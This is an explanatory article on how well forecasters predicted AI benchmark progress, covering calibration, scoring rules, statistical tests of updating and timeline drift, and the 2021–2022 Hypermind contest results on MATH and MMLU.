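# Revised forecasts of AI progress after repeated underestimation, and what they show about calibration

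## What a forecast, a miss and a revision are

In August 2021, a group of paid forecasters expected the best AI system in June 2022 to solve 12.7% of MATH, a collection of competition mathematics problems. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that the result was 50.3%.

A forecast of AI progress is a prediction of how capable AI systems will be at some date, or of when they will reach some level of capability. Jacob Steinhardt, the Berkeley professor who commissioned the 2021 forecasts, is one of several people who saw progress exceed a careful prediction and then raised their next one. Some forecasters have also expected too much progress. The few terms needed to judge such a record come mostly from weather forecasting, where forecasters can check their predictions every day and soon see their errors.

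### Events, scores and dates

The simplest forecast gives the probability of an event that will either happen or not, such as a 70% chance that an AI system passes a certain exam this year.

To forecast a test score, a forecaster spreads probability over all the possible scores and summarises that distribution with a few points. The median is the score that the forecaster thinks the result is equally likely to exceed or fall short of. A 90% credible interval usually runs from the 5th percentile to the 95th, leaving a 5% chance on each side. The percentile of the outcome is the point in the stated distribution where the true result fell. If someone gives a median of 40% and a 90% interval from 25% to 60%, and the result is 60%, the outcome is at the 95th percentile, because the forecaster gave only a 5% chance to anything higher. In July 2022, Steinhardt registered distributions for results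 in June 2023. The result on MATH fell at his 41st percentile and the result on MMLU, a multiple-choice examination, at his 66th, so MATH came in slightly below his median and MMLU above it, and neither result should have surprised him.

For a group, "the median forecast" means the middle member's forecast. It leaves out how unsure each member was.

A timeline is a forecast of the date by which AI will reach a stated level. The same belief can be expressed as a score or a date. The record on a fixed test never goes down, so "the record will be at least 50% in June 2022" and "the record will reach 50% by June 2022" describe the same event and must be given the same probability. An upward revision, meaning a change of forecast towards faster progress, can therefore be a higher score or an earlier date.

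Dates are harder to work with. Their distributions tend to have a long tail of late years, and some forecasters reserve a share for "never". Small differences in assumptions also move them a long way. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) extends a trend in the length of software tasks that AI systems can complete, and projects that systems will handle month-long tasks between mid-2028 and mid-2031. A note on the limits of that work from METR (2026), the evaluation organisation where it was done, cites another group's model in which a single parameter can shift the arrival of an automated programmer from 2028 to 2050. The parameter governs how far growth speeds up, and there is little data on it. The biggest problem for scoring is that a median of 2045 can't be fully tested for two decades. Each year without the event rules out some early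 dates, but until then outsiders have to judge the forecast mostly by the forecaster's revisions.

### Calibration, accuracy and informativeness

*Verifying probabilistic forecasts* (Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues, 2004) defines a forecasting method as calibrated if events that it gives probability p occur with relative frequency p. If a calibrated method gives many events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. Calibration is a property of a set of forecasts, so a single outcome can't establish or refute it, unless an event given 0% happens or an event given 100% doesn't.

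Accuracy is how close the forecasts came to what happened. The usual measure for events is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. Forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe. Someone who believes the probability is q but states p expects a score of q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which equals (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The second term is uncertainty that no choice of p can remove, and the first is zero only when p = q.

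An invented case shows how calibration and accuracy come apart. Three people forecast the same hundred yes-or-no questions, of which fifty turn out "yes".

| Forecaster | What she states | What happens | Calibrated? | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 50% on every question | 50 of 100 are "yes" | Yes | 0.25 |
| Beth | 90% on fifty questions, 10% on the rest | 45 of the first fifty are "yes", 5 of the rest | Yes | 0.09 |
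| Cora | 100% and 0%, on the same two groups as Beth | The same | No, overconfident | 0.10 |

Anna always forecasts the base rate, the overall frequency of "yes". She is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't show which questions are more likely to resolve "yes". Cora's forecasts are more useful than Anna's, even though she is badly calibrated.

For scores and dates the corresponding quality is sharpness, or how tightly a forecast concentrates its probability. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, recommend making forecasts as sharp as possible subject to calibration, and they ran a simulation to show why calibration alone is too weak a test. Each of its 10,000 rounds drew a "state of the atmosphere" at random, then drew the outcome from a bell curve of variance 1 around that state. An ideal forecaster saw the state and gave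 that exact curve as the forecast. A "climatological" forecaster ignored the state and always gave the same wider curve, centred on the long-run average with variance 2. For both forecasters, the outcomes' percentiles within the forecast curves were spread evenly from 0 to 100, with a tenth of them above the 90th, as they should be when forecasts are well calibrated.

The same simulation included a master forecaster who gives each task at random to one of three students. One student always forecasts too high, another too low by the same amount, and the third gives too wide a range. Every forecast is faulty, yet the outcomes' percentiles are again spread almost evenly because the faults cancel. A group of people forecasting AI progress could look well calibrated in the same way if their biases were opposite. The check also needs many outcomes, and while weather services collect thousands,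 people forecasting AI may have only a handful of questions resolved each year.

### Three things people call underestimation

In the mildest sense, forecasters underestimate progress whenever the outcome is above their median forecast, which by definition they should expect half the time. Epoch AI, a research organisation, gives examples from its own survey in *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. On RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine-learning problems, the median forecast was 1.1 and the result was 1.13. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the median forecast was 40% and the result was 40.7%. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults to repair, the median forecast was 88% and the result was 80.9%. The first two forecasts were underestimates in this sense, but that tells us almost nothing about the forecasters.

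An outcome in the far tail is more serious. Steinhardt places the 2022 MATH result there, in the far right of the forecasters' distribution. Even so, the number of questions matters, because people will retell the most surprising result. A calibrated forecaster who answers twenty unrelated questions has a 64% chance of seeing at least one result above her 95th percentile.

A run of five outcomes above the median has a probability of 1 in 32, about 3%, if the questions are independent. Questions about AI seldom are independent. In June 2023, for example, OpenAI's GPT-4 held the record on both MATH and MMLU, with some further training for MATH. If one advance decides all five questions, the chance that all five outcomes are above the median is close to a half.

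A result far out in the tail of a forecast suggests that the range was too narrow or its centre was badly wrong. A long run of results modestly above the centre suggests that the centre was too low, even if every result fell within the range. Forecasters can make either mistake without the other.

### What the main yardsticks measure

Much of the record concerns two benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks on which researchers score AI systems. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced one made up of 12,500 problems from school mathematics competitions, with 5,000 set aside for testing. An answer counted as right only if it matched the correct one exactly. Models at the time scored between 3.0% and 6.9%. The team also gave twenty of the problems to university students, who had an hour and no calculator. One who disliked mathematics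 got 40%, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 90%. The team forecast that, if accuracy kept rising with model size at the rate they saw, a model would need about 10³⁵ parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to reach 40%. The largest model they tested had 175 billion. They concluded that the field would need new algorithms.

MMLU is broader and easier to guess on. In *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) collected 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Each question has four options, so blind guessing scores 25% on average. The largest version of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, scored 43.9%, and untrained online workers scored 34.5%. The expert score of 89.8% is an estimate that rests partly on educated guesses.

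A benchmark score also depends on the rules. After Steinhardt's June 2023 deadline, a commenter pointed out that GPT-4 had scored 84.3% on MATH using a tool that runs code, far above the 69.6% that had counted at the deadline. The forecasting question had excluded calculators since early 2022 because brute-force computation makes many of the problems much easier. A forecaster who missed that rule could have judged AI progress accurately and still answered the question wrong.

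METR's time horizon replaces percentages with human working time. Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software. The shortest took seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script; one of the eight-hour tasks was to speed up a trading program thirtyfold. They paid skilled professionals to do most of them against the clock, estimated the rest, and then set AI systems to the same work. For each system they fitted the curve

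probability of success = σ(β · (log h − log t)),

where t is the human time for the task, β sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer, and σ is the S-shaped logistic function, which equals one half at zero. A task of length t = h therefore has a predicted success rate of 50%, and h is the system's 50% time horizon. For OpenAI's o3 it was about 110 minutes. The 80% horizon, where the same curve crosses 80%, was four to six times shorter across the systems. Between 2019 and early 2025 the 50% horizon doubled about every 207 days.

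The time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take people, and an AI system with a two-hour horizon usually finishes a two-hour task much faster than a person would. It also doesn't succeed half the time on every two-hour task. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Multiplying the horizon by the same factor isn't always equally difficult, either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

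The outcome of a forecast can itself be uncertain. METR estimated the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. A forecaster whose 95th percentile was eight hours could not tell from that measurement whether she had missed. By May 2026 METR was calling any value above 16 hours unreliable on its existing tasks. Its update that November added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. AI systems also designed evaluations for METR's staff, who judged none of them useful, though progress on tasks with checkable answers had continued. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues add in the title of their post on the update, *AI R&D-relevant model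 capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". A surprising benchmark result is therefore a weaker reason to revise a timeline about research or judgement than to revise the next benchmark forecast.

### Who makes the forecasts, and what a revision is

Four kinds of forecaster appear throughout this report, and the categories overlap. Superforecasters are generalists with a proven record in earlier tournaments, mostly on geopolitics. Domain experts know AI, but few have practice in stating probabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute gave both groups the same questions in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). Crowds forecast on platforms such as Metaculus, which is open to the public, and Hypermind, which supplied the paid forecasters of 2021. Some individuals, such as Steinhardt, publish predictions under their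 own names. A participant in both the XPT and Hypermind's contest recalled that Hypermind's form had limited how wide a distribution could be, so some forecasts there were narrower than what the forecasters believed.

A miss is the gap between a forecast and the outcome. A revision is the change from a forecast to a later forecast of the same thing by the same person or group, and it may come well before any outcome. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a post from the blog Planned Obsolescence, gives an example. Its author made predictions for the year in mid-January, and by early March the one for METR's time horizon already looked clearly too conservative.

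Forecasters may revise because of new results or because they find a mistake in their old reasoning. The measure itself may also change, as it did in March 2026, when METR corrected an error in its statistical method that had affected its measurements. A crowd's median can move because different people took part. When the revisions nearly all go one way, the forecasters may be underreacting, which means moving less than the evidence warrants each time, so that the next piece of evidence pushes them in the same direction again. They may also have responded correctly to news that happened to point one way, or a single large surprise may have affected several questions at once. A history of upward revisions could therefore reflect poor judgement, good updating, or neither.

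## What correct updating predicts about revisions

A forecaster who updates correctly should expect their future revisions to average zero. The proof is short. Economists have used this result to build tests that need only a record of someone's forecasts, so nobody has to decide what each piece of evidence meant.

### Today's probability is the average of tomorrow's

Bayes' rule gives the correct probability of a claim after new evidence. Let H be a claim, such as "an AI system will win this competition by 2030", and let E be something the forecaster may see next month, such as a strong test result. If she sees E, her new probability is

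P(H | E) = P(H and E) / P(E).

If E doesn't happen, it is P(H and not-E) / P(not-E). She doesn't yet know which she will see, so she weights each new probability by its chance:

P(H | E) · P(E) + P(H | not-E) · P(not-E) = P(H and E) + P(H and not-E) = P(H).

The left side is the probability she expects to hold next month, and the right side is her probability today. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale, meaning that the expected next value equals the present one, whatever has happened so far. The LessWrong forum entry *Conservation of Expected Evidence* lists two other names for this property, the law of total expectation and the law of iterated expectations. A forecaster at 30% who expects to be at 40% on average next year should say 40% now.

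The law restricts only the average revision, so the direction of a revision can still be very predictable. Carlsmith (2023), in *Predictable updating about AI risk*, gives the case of someone who is 99% sure who won an election and is about to open the newspaper. Her confidence will almost certainly rise by one point, to 100%, but it has a 1% chance of falling by 99 points, so the expected change is zero.

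A forecaster can even expect to revise towards something that she thinks won't happen. In another of Carlsmith's examples, people in a boat think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is no waterfall, a sign at the halfway point will tell them. They think one waterfall in ten is big enough to kill them, so they put their chance of dying at 8%. There is an 80% chance that they will see no sign and raise that estimate to 10%. Otherwise they will lower it to zero. The two-point rise is four times as likely as the eight-point fall, so the expected change is zero.

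The law also limits how often large rises can happen. A probability should have at most a 1-in-x chance of ever growing x-fold, since otherwise those cases alone would push the average above its starting value. From 5%, the chance of ever reaching 40% is at most one in eight. Carlsmith applies the limit to his 5% estimate of catastrophe from AI, which he more than doubled soon after publishing it. He should have thought a rise that large less likely than not. A reader of Carlsmith's essay applies the same limit to repeated swings between 20% and 30%. The move up has a probability of at most 2/3. The move back down has a probability of at most 7/8, because it raises the chance of "no" from 70% to 80%. Ten full swings up and back therefore have a probability of at most (2/3 × 7/8)¹⁰, which is less than half a percent.

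These averages cover every way the forecaster thinks the world might be, but she lives in only one of them. Suppose she starts with even odds on whether progress is fast or slow, and each year brings a signal that is right three times in four. One "fast" signal takes her from 50% to 75%, and two take her to 90%. If progress is fast, her probability will average 62.5% after one year and 70% after two. If it is slow, the averages will be 37.5% and 30%. The average across both worlds stays at 50%, but in the fast world even forecasters who make no mistakes will tend to revise upwards, and AI forecasters will tend to do so together because they are all watching the same world.

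### Revisions that earlier revisions predict

If the expected next revision is zero whether the last one was a rise or a fall, successive revisions should be uncorrelated. Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, turned this into a test. He calls forecasts weakly efficient if past revisions don't help to predict later revisions or the final error. "Weakly" means that the test covers only whether forecasters used the information in their own past forecasts. Nordhaus ran 51 tests on forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices, and found a positive correlation in 50 of them, which means that forecasters who had just raised a number tended to raise it again.

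*Empirical Tests of the Rationality of Economic Forecasters* (Nordhaus and Durlauf, 1984) examined about 1,200 revisions from 1978 to 1982 in the forecasts of four major economic forecasters and their consensus. It concluded that the forecasters processed news slowly, in a pattern consistent with a dislike of large, rapid changes.

The test works only on successive forecasts of the same event. *Efficient probability sequences* (Regnier, 2014) illustrates this with forecasts of strong winds in New York as Hurricane Sandy approached in 2012. The forecast probability for two days ahead was 6% on 26 October, 42% on 27 October and under 1% on 28 October. Each figure is for a different day, so the changes between them aren't revisions. Similarly, a forecaster who predicts a benchmark score of 50% for one year and 70% for the next hasn't revised a forecast upward.

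Regnier also extends Nordhaus's condition to probabilities. Forecasts are efficient if no formula based on earlier forecasts would score better than the latest one. Events given a 60% probability should then happen 60% of the time, whether the forecast has just climbed from 20% or dropped from 90%. If a forecaster underreacts, events whose probability has just climbed to 60% will happen more than 60% of the time.

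Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2015), in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*, compare revisions with the errors that remain. In its simplest form, their test fits the line

outcome − current forecast = α + β · (current forecast − previous forecast) + noise.

With correct updating, β is zero, because the last revision does not help predict the remaining error. A positive β means that forecasters underreacted. If β is 0.5 and they have just raised a predicted score by ten points, the actual score will on average be five points higher than the new forecast. The evidence warranted a fifteen-point revision, and they made two-thirds of it. In general, they make 1/(1 + β) of the warranted revision. A negative β means that they revised too far. Using American and international data from professional forecasters and others, Coibion and Gorodnichenko found pervasive signs that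 forecasters absorb news slowly.

A group's β can be positive even when every member updates correctly. Suppose an unknown quantity has a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and each forecaster sees a private measurement of it with an error of variance 1. Each forecaster's best forecast is half of their measurement. In a large group the measurement errors cancel, so the average forecast is half of the true value. The group has then revised its forecast from 0 by the same amount as its remaining error, which makes its β 1, even though each member's β is zero. A panel's median can lag in this way whenever its members know different things. Published benchmark results are available to everyone, so this explanation is weaker for panels forecasting AI progress, though some members may not have read the results.

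### How far a probability should move

*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2021) examines the size of revisions. It measures movement as the sum of the squared changes in a probability, p, and uncertainty as p(1 − p), which is largest when p is 50% and zero when p is 0% or 100%. For someone who updates correctly, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

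For a single step from p to q, the difference between the two quantities is

(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q).

The expected value of q is p by the martingale property, so the right side averages zero. No uncertainty remains once the answer is known, so a question that starts at p should show total movement of p(1 − p) on average.

Two tosses of a fair coin are enough to check this. The chance of two heads starts at 25%. If the first toss is tails, the chance drops to zero, and the movement (the sum of squared changes) is 1/16. If the first toss is heads, the chance rises to 50% and then goes to 0% or 100%, for a total of 1/16 + 1/4 = 5/16. Each case happens half the time, so the average is 3/16, which equals 0.25 × 0.75.

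If a forecaster's probability goes from 10% to 30%, 50%, 70% and finally 100%, her movement is 0.04 + 0.04 + 0.04 + 0.09 = 0.21, more than twice the expected 0.09. The table compares her sequence with three real ones that Regnier reports. Two are from the National Hurricane Center, for winds above 34 knots in New York on successive days during Sandy, and one is from the election forecasters FiveThirtyEight, for a Republican majority in the US Senate in 2012.

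| Event | Successive probabilities and outcome | Movement | Expected at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented case | 10, 30, 50, 70, 100% | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| Winds, 29 October | 14, 31, 42, 80, 92, 100% | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Winds, 28 October | 6, 6, 11, 4, 0% | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Senate majority | 42.5, 55, 47.5, 19.8, 8.1, 4.7, 0% | 0.12 | 0.24 |

An event forecast at 14% should happen about one time in seven, and when it does, the probability has to rise from 14% to 100%. The forecasts for 29 October were revised upwards every time, and the storm arrived that day. Looking only at that day makes the forecasters seem too slow to see it coming.

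A single path therefore proves little. Up to 43% of correct updaters who start at 10% could show movement of 0.21 or more, since a larger share would push the average above 0.09. Augenblick and Rabin calculate that a single path from 10% would need movement above 1.64 to rule out correct updating at the usual 5% level. Too little movement on one path can't rule it out at all. They give the example of a politician who loses an election if he makes a single gaffe, where the campaign lasts 100 days and the overall chance of a gaffe is one half. Each day without a gaffe slightly raises his chance of winning, so if he makes none, observers will revise upward 100 times in a row, with total movement of only about 0.003. Half of all such campaigns go this way, even when observers update correctly.

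An average over many questions can reveal faulty updating, as long as it includes the questions where nothing dramatic happened and the questions don't all depend on the same events. The test divides total movement by the total fall in uncertainty, and a ratio far from 1 is evidence against correct updating. Augenblick and Rabin's rule of thumb is to have total movement of at least 3, which takes about 33 resolved questions that started at 10%, or 12 that started at 50%. The forecasts can be far apart in time, because someone who updates correctly should satisfy the equation even if they report only once a year.

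They applied the test to more than three thousand people who had forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. The forecasters' probabilities moved 20% more than the fall in uncertainty justified. Noise in the stated numbers also adds movement, but it could produce an excess that large only if someone whose real belief was 50% gave answers scattered over a range nearly 50 points wide. Excess movement usually means that people overreact to news or neglect base rates, so these forecasters' typical fault was the opposite of the one Nordhaus found in economists. The strength of the news may explain part of the difference. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021), Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler found that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in betting and financial markets. If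 this holds for AI, the same person may make too much of a routine announcement and too little of a breakthrough.

The movement test is poor at detecting a steady drift in one direction, which is the pattern at issue in AI forecasting. A rise that starts below 50% counts as too much movement and one that starts above 50% as too little, so on a long climb the two partly cancel. A rise that starts at exactly 50% adds nothing. In the invented path, the steps contribute +0.16, +0.08, 0 and −0.12 to the difference between movement and the fall in uncertainty. Augenblick and Rabin accept that other tests are better at catching a drift towards one particular answer. The simplest is to word many questions so that "yes" always means faster progress, then average the revisions with their signs. If forecasters update correctly, the average should be close to zero.

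### Why a median date can drift

Movement in probabilities has a natural limit because they run from 0 to 1, but dates have no such scale. Augenblick and Rabin prove that any sequence of expected values, however wild, can be likely for someone who updates correctly, as long as nobody knows how uncertain she was. If she gives her uncertainty, the equation applies in another form, with the expected squared movement in her mean date equal to the expected fall in its variance. For a forecaster whose timeline has a standard deviation of 15 years, the squared revisions should add up to about 225 by the time the event happens. One revision of 15 years would reach that total, as would nine revisions of five years.

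Forecasters usually publish a median date, and the median isn't a martingale at all. Suppose someone gives even odds to two views of when a certain AI system will arrive. On one view the chance is 20% a year, and on the other it is 2% a year. The probability that it hasn't arrived after t years is

½ · 0.8ᵗ + ½ · 0.98ᵗ,

which falls to one half at about t = 8. Her median is year 8.

Five years pass and nothing arrives. The probability of this was 0.8⁵ = 0.33 under the fast view and 0.98⁵ = 0.90 under the slow view, so by Bayes' rule she now gives the fast view 27% and the slow view 73%. Her median remaining wait, s, satisfies 0.27 · 0.8ˢ + 0.73 · 0.98ˢ = 0.5. This gives about 19 years, so her median is now year 24.

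| Years without arrival | Probability of the fast view | Median, counted from the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | year 8 |
| 1 | 45% | year 11 |
| 2 | 40% | year 14 |
| 3 | 35% | year 17 |
| 5 | 27% | year 24 |
| 10 | 12% | year 38 |

In five years her median has moved 16 years later, with every revision in the same direction, though she made no error. She could have predicted this, because the chance of arrival in the first year was only 11%. Before that year began, there was an 89% chance that her median would move from about year 8 to about year 11.

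Her probability for a fixed deadline stays the same on average, as correct updating requires. At the start she gives arrival by year 8 a probability of 49%. After one year that probability is either 100%, if the system has arrived, or 43%, if it hasn't. These outcomes have probabilities of 11% and 89%, so the average is still 49%. Her mean date starts at year 27.5, and its expected value after one year is also 27.5, because the small chance of a very early arrival balances the likely delay.

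A median can also drift towards earlier dates when a forecaster updates correctly. Suppose a forecaster gives a 45% chance to arrival in year 10 and a 55% chance to arrival in year 40, so her median is year 40. An experiment next year has an 80% chance of succeeding. Success would raise the probability of the early date to 55%, and failure would cut it to 5%. Weighted by their chances, these average to her present 45%. Her median therefore has an 80% chance of moving thirty years earlier, to year 10. Success would move her mean by only three years, from 26.5 to 23.5. Real timelines are smoother, but a forecaster whose probability is split between "soon" and "much later" can have a median that jumps on modest news.

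To check such a forecaster, a reader needs the probability she gives, at each revision, that the milestone will arrive by each of a few fixed years. A reader who has only her medians can't tell whether she is underreacting or the medians are moving as they normally would for a skewed distribution.

### Misses that share a cause

If the questions are independent, a calibrated forecaster has a 1 in 256 chance of seeing eight results in a row above their medians, but questions about AI are seldom independent.

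Suppose instead that the errors are normally distributed and that any two of them have a correlation of 0.5. One can build each error from a shared part Z and a part eᵢ that belongs to its own question:

errorᵢ = (Z + eᵢ) / √2,

where Z and the eight eᵢ are independent draws from the standard normal curve. Each error then has variance 1. Any two have only Z in common, which gives the correlation of 0.5. All eight errors are positive if every eᵢ is larger than −Z. The curve is symmetric, so −Z is itself a draw from it, independent of the others. There are now nine independent draws from one curve, and all the errors are positive exactly when −Z is the smallest of the nine. Each draw is equally likely to be the smallest, so the probability is 1/9.

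By the same argument, the probability for n questions is 1/(n + 1). If the questions were independent, it would be 1/2ⁿ. The last column of the table gives the number of fair coin tosses that would all land heads with probability 1/(n + 1).

| Results above the median | If independent | If correlated at 0.5 | Equivalent coin tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 2 | 1 in 4 | 1 in 3 | 1.6 |
| 5 of 5 | 1 in 32 | 1 in 6 | 2.6 |
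| 8 of 8 | 1 in 256 | 1 in 9 | 3.2 |
| 20 of 20 | 1 in about a million | 1 in 21 | 4.4 |

Extra questions help even less for estimating someone's average bias. If the errors have pairwise correlation ρ, the average of n errors is as precise as the average of n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. At a correlation of 0.5, eight questions give about as much precision as 1.8 independent questions, and adding more can't raise that figure above 2.

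Correlation also makes repeated extreme misses more likely. If two results are independent, the probability that both exceed a calibrated forecaster's 95th percentiles is 1 in 400. If one cause drives both, so that the second miss always accompanies the first, the probability is 1 in 20. If the results are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.5, it is about 1 in 80.

The correlation of 0.5 is an illustration and was not measured on AI benchmarks. A shared cause doesn't fully excuse a forecaster's misses. If she knows that one new model could raise every score at once, she should allow for it with wide ranges on each question. If she misses them all by a long way, she has made one mistake, possibly a large one.

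The 1-in-9 figure applies when she makes all eight forecasts before seeing any of the results. If she instead makes each forecast after seeing the previous result, and updates correctly, each new result has an even chance of landing above her median, whatever caused the earlier misses. The probability of eight misses in a row is then 1 in 256 again. One benchmark that exceeds a forecaster's updated median eight years in a row is therefore much stronger evidence against her than eight benchmarks that all exceed her forecasts in a single year.

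### What a run of upward revisions can establish

A run of results above a forecaster's medians is evidence of bias to the extent that bias makes the run more likely. Suppose 80% of results land above a biased forecaster's medians. On eight independent questions, she has a 17% chance of seeing all eight land above, against 0.4% for an unbiased forecaster. A reader who began with even odds on bias should end at about 43 to 1. If the errors are correlated at 0.5, the chances are about 42% and 11%, and the reader should end at a little under 4 to 1. A reader who already had reason to trust the forecaster should end with lower odds of bias in either case.

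Those figures concern results. Revisions made before any result are harder to interpret because the number of revisions means so little, as the hundred quiet days of the election campaign show. The size of a revision is more informative. Under correct updating, a rise from 5% to 40% on one question had at most a 1-in-8 chance of happening, and a rise from 2% to 40% had at most a 1-in-20 chance. If the same forecaster makes several such rises on questions with little in common, the chances can be multiplied, and it soon becomes hard to believe that the forecaster is updating correctly. But if a single model release prompted all the rises, they are close to one observation.

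Even a convincing case of this kind may only show that her first forecast was badly wrong, since someone can start from a poor estimate and then update correctly on all later evidence. To establish underreaction, one has to show that the revisions were too small. They were if results keep missing the revised forecasts in the same direction as before, or if events happen more often than forecast after their stated probability has been raised. Both checks need resolved questions, which short-range benchmark forecasts can supply within a year or two. A timeline that has moved from 2050 to 2035 can't be checked that soon.

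A run of upward revisions does not by itself predict the next revision. However many times a forecaster has just raised her probability, the expected change at her next revision is zero if she updates correctly and positive if she underreacts. A reader who expects the run to continue, without evidence that she underreacts, is assuming the underreaction that the run was supposed to prove.

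## Contests and tournaments of 2021 to 2022, scored

Two forecasting contests from 2021 and 2022 now have enough results to compare forecasters' probabilities with what happened. Both gave forecasters some incentive to be accurate. The forecasters' largest errors about AI concerned language models, whose abilities they nearly always underestimated. In both contests, they also expected too much on some questions.

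### The Hypermind contest of 2021

In August 2021 Steinhardt's research group at Berkeley opened a contest on Hypermind about four benchmarks: MATH, MMLU, Adversarial CIFAR-10 and Something Something v2. Adversarial CIFAR-10 tests robustness by having a system sort small photographs into ten categories after someone has altered the pixels slightly to fool it. Something Something v2 tests whether a system can recognise what a person is doing with an object in a short video. For each benchmark, forecasters gave a probability distribution for the best score that any system would have reached by 30 June in each year from 2022 to 2025. Entries closed at the end of September. Hypermind typically pays its forecasters by a proper scoring rule, which, like the Brier score, rewards people most for stating what they believe.

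| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result | Position in the crowd's distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | Far upper tail |
| MMLU | 57.1% | About 68% | Far upper tail |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | Somewhat higher | Upper side, within the plausible range |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | 70.4% | Somewhat lower | Lower side, within the plausible range |

Three of the four results were above the forecast, and the MATH result was far above it. According to a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, the forecasters thought it extremely unlikely that any model would exceed 20%. They had also predicted about 52% for June 2025. Minerva, the Google model that set the new record, came within two points of that three years early.

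Steinhardt had thought the forecasters too optimistic. When he first saw their forecast for 2025, he wrote that he wasn't sure his own range would have included 50%, though he assumed that they were right and he was wrong. He believes most machine-learning researchers expected even less progress than he did, and recalls someone telling his group that MATH was pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do. This is weak evidence of what researchers expected, since none of them is known to have registered a forecast for the same date.

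Google published the 50.3% result on 30 June 2022, the day the question closed, apparently by coincidence. The previous record was about 7%, so if the paper had come out one day later, the crowd's forecast of 12.7% would have been slightly too optimistic about mathematics instead of far too pessimistic.

The crowd's mistake was to give almost no probability to a jump in the record. The record on a new benchmark can stay flat until somebody trains a system for that kind of problem, and then it jumps. A low median was still defensible in 2021. Suppose a forecaster had given a 30% chance to a jump to somewhere around 50%, and a 70% chance to no jump. Her median would have been about 8%, lower than the crowd's, yet the result would have fallen near her 85th percentile.

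One reader of Steinhardt's results thought, admittedly with hindsight, that even a score of 80% on MATH had deserved more than a 5% chance. He pointed to LAMBADA, an older test of language models, on which the best score rose from 7.3% in the paper that introduced it to 49% within a year. He also noted that researchers had tried only a couple of models on MATH by mid-2021, so nobody knew how much a serious attempt would achieve.

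### Could the contest itself explain the miss?

Hypermind limited how wide forecasters could make their distributions, which would make some results look more surprising than they were. Eli Lifland, a forecaster who took part and published his predictions, had complained about the limit in his notes on MMLU. After the results came in, he put a 40% chance on his 90% interval for MMLU having contained the result if there had been no limit. On MATH he hadn't used all the spread that the site allowed, and he was 90% sure that the result would have been above his 95th percentile even without the limit. The limit may therefore explain some of the error on MMLU, but it explains little of the error on MATH.

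Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a good track record and a particular interest in AI, to predict the best MATH score in 2026 using a tool that accepted any distribution. Minerva's score in June 2022 was at about the 75th percentile of their forecast for 2026, which means they had given roughly a 75% chance that the record would still be lower four years later. Because a record can't fall, their forecast implied at most a 25% chance of a score that high by June 2022, and they presumably thought it much less likely than that. Higher pay, an interest in AI and a better tool did not prevent the error.

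A commenter on *Personal forecasting retrospective*, a review of one forecaster's predictions from 2020 to 2022, argued that since all the forecasts had been too slow, human-level AI would probably also come sooner than expected. The reply was that a few results didn't justify a strong update, because an earlier analysis of AI questions on Metaculus had leaned toward the opposite conclusion. That analysis, from July 2021, covered 64 resolved questions. According to Open Philanthropy's summary, it found weak and inconclusive evidence that the crowd had expected faster progress than occurred.

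The reply gave MATH and MMLU more weight than an average Metaculus question, but not enough to strongly outweigh the older record, which was reasonable in 2022. The two findings are compatible, since a crowd can be roughly right about AI as a whole while being badly wrong about language models. Hypermind's results fit this pattern, with large errors on both language benchmarks and small errors in opposite directions on the two vision benchmarks.

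### The second year

On 17 July 2022, about two weeks after Minerva's result, Steinhardt registered his own distributions for June 2023. The final scores were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU, at his 41st and 66th percentiles. The Metaculus crowd's forecasts on the same day were slightly higher than his. He judged them slightly better, because his larger error was on MMLU, where the result was above his median.

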